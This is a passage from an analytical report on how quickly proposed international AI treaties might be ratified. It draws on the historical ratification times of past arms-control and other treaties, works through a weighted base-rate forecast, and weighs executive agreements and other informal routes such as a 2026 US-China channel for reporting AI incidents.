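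The closest precedents are the charters of other international organisations. The charter of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took six months to enter into force, that of the International Atomic Energy Agency nine months and that of the International Renewable Energy Agency 17 months. On that record, the Shanghai agreement would take effect during 2027. But these charters all took effect, and others have failed. More than 50 countries signed the final act of a 1948 conference that drew up the charter of an International Trade Organization, but the organization never came into being because the American Congress did not approve the charter.

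A country commits to much less by joining an organisation that promotes cooperation than by accepting a limit on AI training. Fast ratification in this case would show that the members want a forum, but it would be poor evidence that they would accept restrictions.

| Proposal | States it could not do without | Closest past treaties | Time from a finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons protocol | United States, Russia, China | Later protocols to the same convention | 2.6 to 3.0 years |
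| Separate ban on autonomous weapons | The same three | Mines, cluster munitions, nuclear prohibition | 1.2 to 3.3 years |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | United States, China | Washington–Moscow treaties, chemical weapons | 4 months to never |
| Miotti's treaty | United States, China | Treaties needing two or three ratifications | 1 month to 7 years |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China; the United States for a global role | Charters of other organisations | 6 months to never |

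### A weighted example

When several classes of past treaties are plausible comparisons, a forecaster can give each a weight. Suppose governments have finished the text of an agreement like Scher and colleagues', and the forecaster wants the chance that it will bind both leading powers within two or five years.

The first class is the ten treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The second is the twelve multilateral arms treaties plus the Comprehensive Test Ban. A treaty in either class counts as a success if it was in force for both countries, the leading rivals in those cases.

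| Both powers bound | Washington–Moscow treaties | Multilateral arms treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Within five years | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

If *w* is the weight on the first class, the combined chance is

$$P=w\,P_1+(1-w)\,P_2$$

Equal weights are a reasonable starting point because two rivals would run the agreement but any country could join. They give 37 per cent for two years and 53 per cent for five years.

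| Weight on Washington–Moscow treaties | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 37% | 53% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |

Changing the weight from 25 to 75 per cent adds 13 percentage points to the two-year forecast but only seven to the five-year one. The definition of success has a larger effect. If a multilateral treaty counted as a success once it was in force for any party, 12 of the 13 would succeed within five years, and the equal-weight five-year forecast would rise from 53 to 76 per cent.

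Signatures would also change the forecast more than the choice of weights would. Washington and Moscow both signed eight of the 13 multilateral treaties, and six of those eight bound both countries within five years. If the United States and China both signed an AI agreement, the equal-weight forecast would therefore rise to about 68 per cent.

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 13 cases. A true rate anywhere from about 20 to 75 per cent could have produced six successes. One of the six, the Chemical Weapons Convention, bound Russia less than six weeks before the five-year mark.

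The forecasts also make the large assumption that negotiators have finished a text. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the chance of a finished AI text by the end of 2028 is 10 per cent, the chance that a text is finished by then and binds both powers within five years of its completion is only about 5 per cent.

### Does treaty history still apply?

Some people who want strict limits on AI doubt that these records are relevant, because AI changes much faster than the technologies that past treaties covered and a serious accident could suddenly change governments' priorities. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and they want a text ready to adopt quickly. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as governments feared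 nuclear war in the 1960s.

There is good evidence that fear speeds up ratification. The treaties in the earlier tables that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed between 1963 and 1972 took a median of under seven months to enter into force. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which required the approval of all 30 members. Twenty-eight of them ratified the accession protocols within three months, and the US Senate voted within 30 days of signature.

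Sceptics reply that fear of a technology does not remove constitutional requirements or rivalries between states. The United States still needs two-thirds of its Senate to approve a treaty, and a country leading in AI still has to trust that its rival is not cheating. In Geneva, the United States and Russia did not accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons despite ten years of rapid progress in the technology. Disasters do not reliably speed up treaties either. The post-Chernobyl conventions entered into force quickly partly because they needed only three states to join. After COVID-19, governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they still had to negotiate an annex before it could open for signature.

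The NATO case seems to support the sceptics' concern about rivalry but not their concern about procedure. Parliaments can approve a treaty in weeks when their leaders treat it as urgent, so years of delay usually reflect low priority or disagreement. But Finland still waited nine months in all and Sweden 20, because Turkey and Hungary were the last two members to approve. One unwilling state could delay accession however quickly the others acted, and at least two states could delay an AI agreement in the same way.

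Fear may also take time to produce treaties. The Partial Test Ban came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion, and only after the Cuban missile crisis. A forecaster who expects an AI disaster should therefore assign a higher probability to a signed agreement and give more weight to the fast cases, without discarding the slow ones.

Any delay does matter more for AI because the technology advances quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during ratification, a fixed limit on computing would, by the time it took effect, permit systems that would have needed much more computing when the agreement was signed.

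| Wait before entry into force | Computing on signature day for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 6 months (INF treaty) | 1.7 times the limit |
| 2.2 years (Washington–Moscow median) | 11 times |
| 4.3 years (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 110 times |

The draft agreement lets a technical body lower the limit quickly, but only after the agreement is in force. Negotiators could instead write the text to include a limit that falls over time, or have the main parties apply the agreement provisionally from signature.

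### Agreements that avoid ratification

Governments can also avoid the wait for ratification. In the United States, the president can conclude an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. A non-binding accord needs no ratification because it creates only a political commitment.

The United States and China took a step of this kind in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Scher and colleagues place a similar channel near the start of their staged route to a full agreement.

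Such arrangements can start very quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their crisis hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. It took effect the same day, and the link was working by the end of August. In September 1991, with even less diplomacy, the United States promised to withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and the Soviet Union announced matching steps eight days later. By contrast, START I, signed in July 1991, took more than three years to enter into force.

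An agreement reached quickly can hide unfinished work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by 17 November 2026, public statements still left out who would staff the AI channel and what would follow an alert. A ratified treaty might have had the same gaps, but legislators would have had a chance to ask about them.

Informal agreements also tend to be easier to abandon. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, in 2018 without having to give notice. Ratification offers only limited protection, though, since the United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties after giving six months' notice. Some informal arrangements also last. Washington and Moscow broadly kept to SALT II's limits until 1986, although the treaty never entered into force, and governments applied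 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years.

The lack of verification is a more serious loss. The 1991 promises included no inspections, and the United States could never confirm how many short-range weapons Russia kept. Rivals may accept this for weapons they no longer want, but they are unlikely to accept it for a technology that each fears the other will develop in secret.

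A limit on AI training would also have to bind private companies. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to empower a national agency and penalise forbidden research. In the United States, new criminal penalties need an act of Congress, so a president who avoided the Senate's treaty vote would still need legislation, though a simple majority in each chamber might be enough.

If the experts' text on autonomous weapons from the Geneva talks becomes a non-binding framework, it could apply from the day governments adopt it, perhaps in late 2028. A protocol adopted the same day would probably not bind anyone until 2031. The United States would be more likely to support the framework, but no government would be legally required to follow it.
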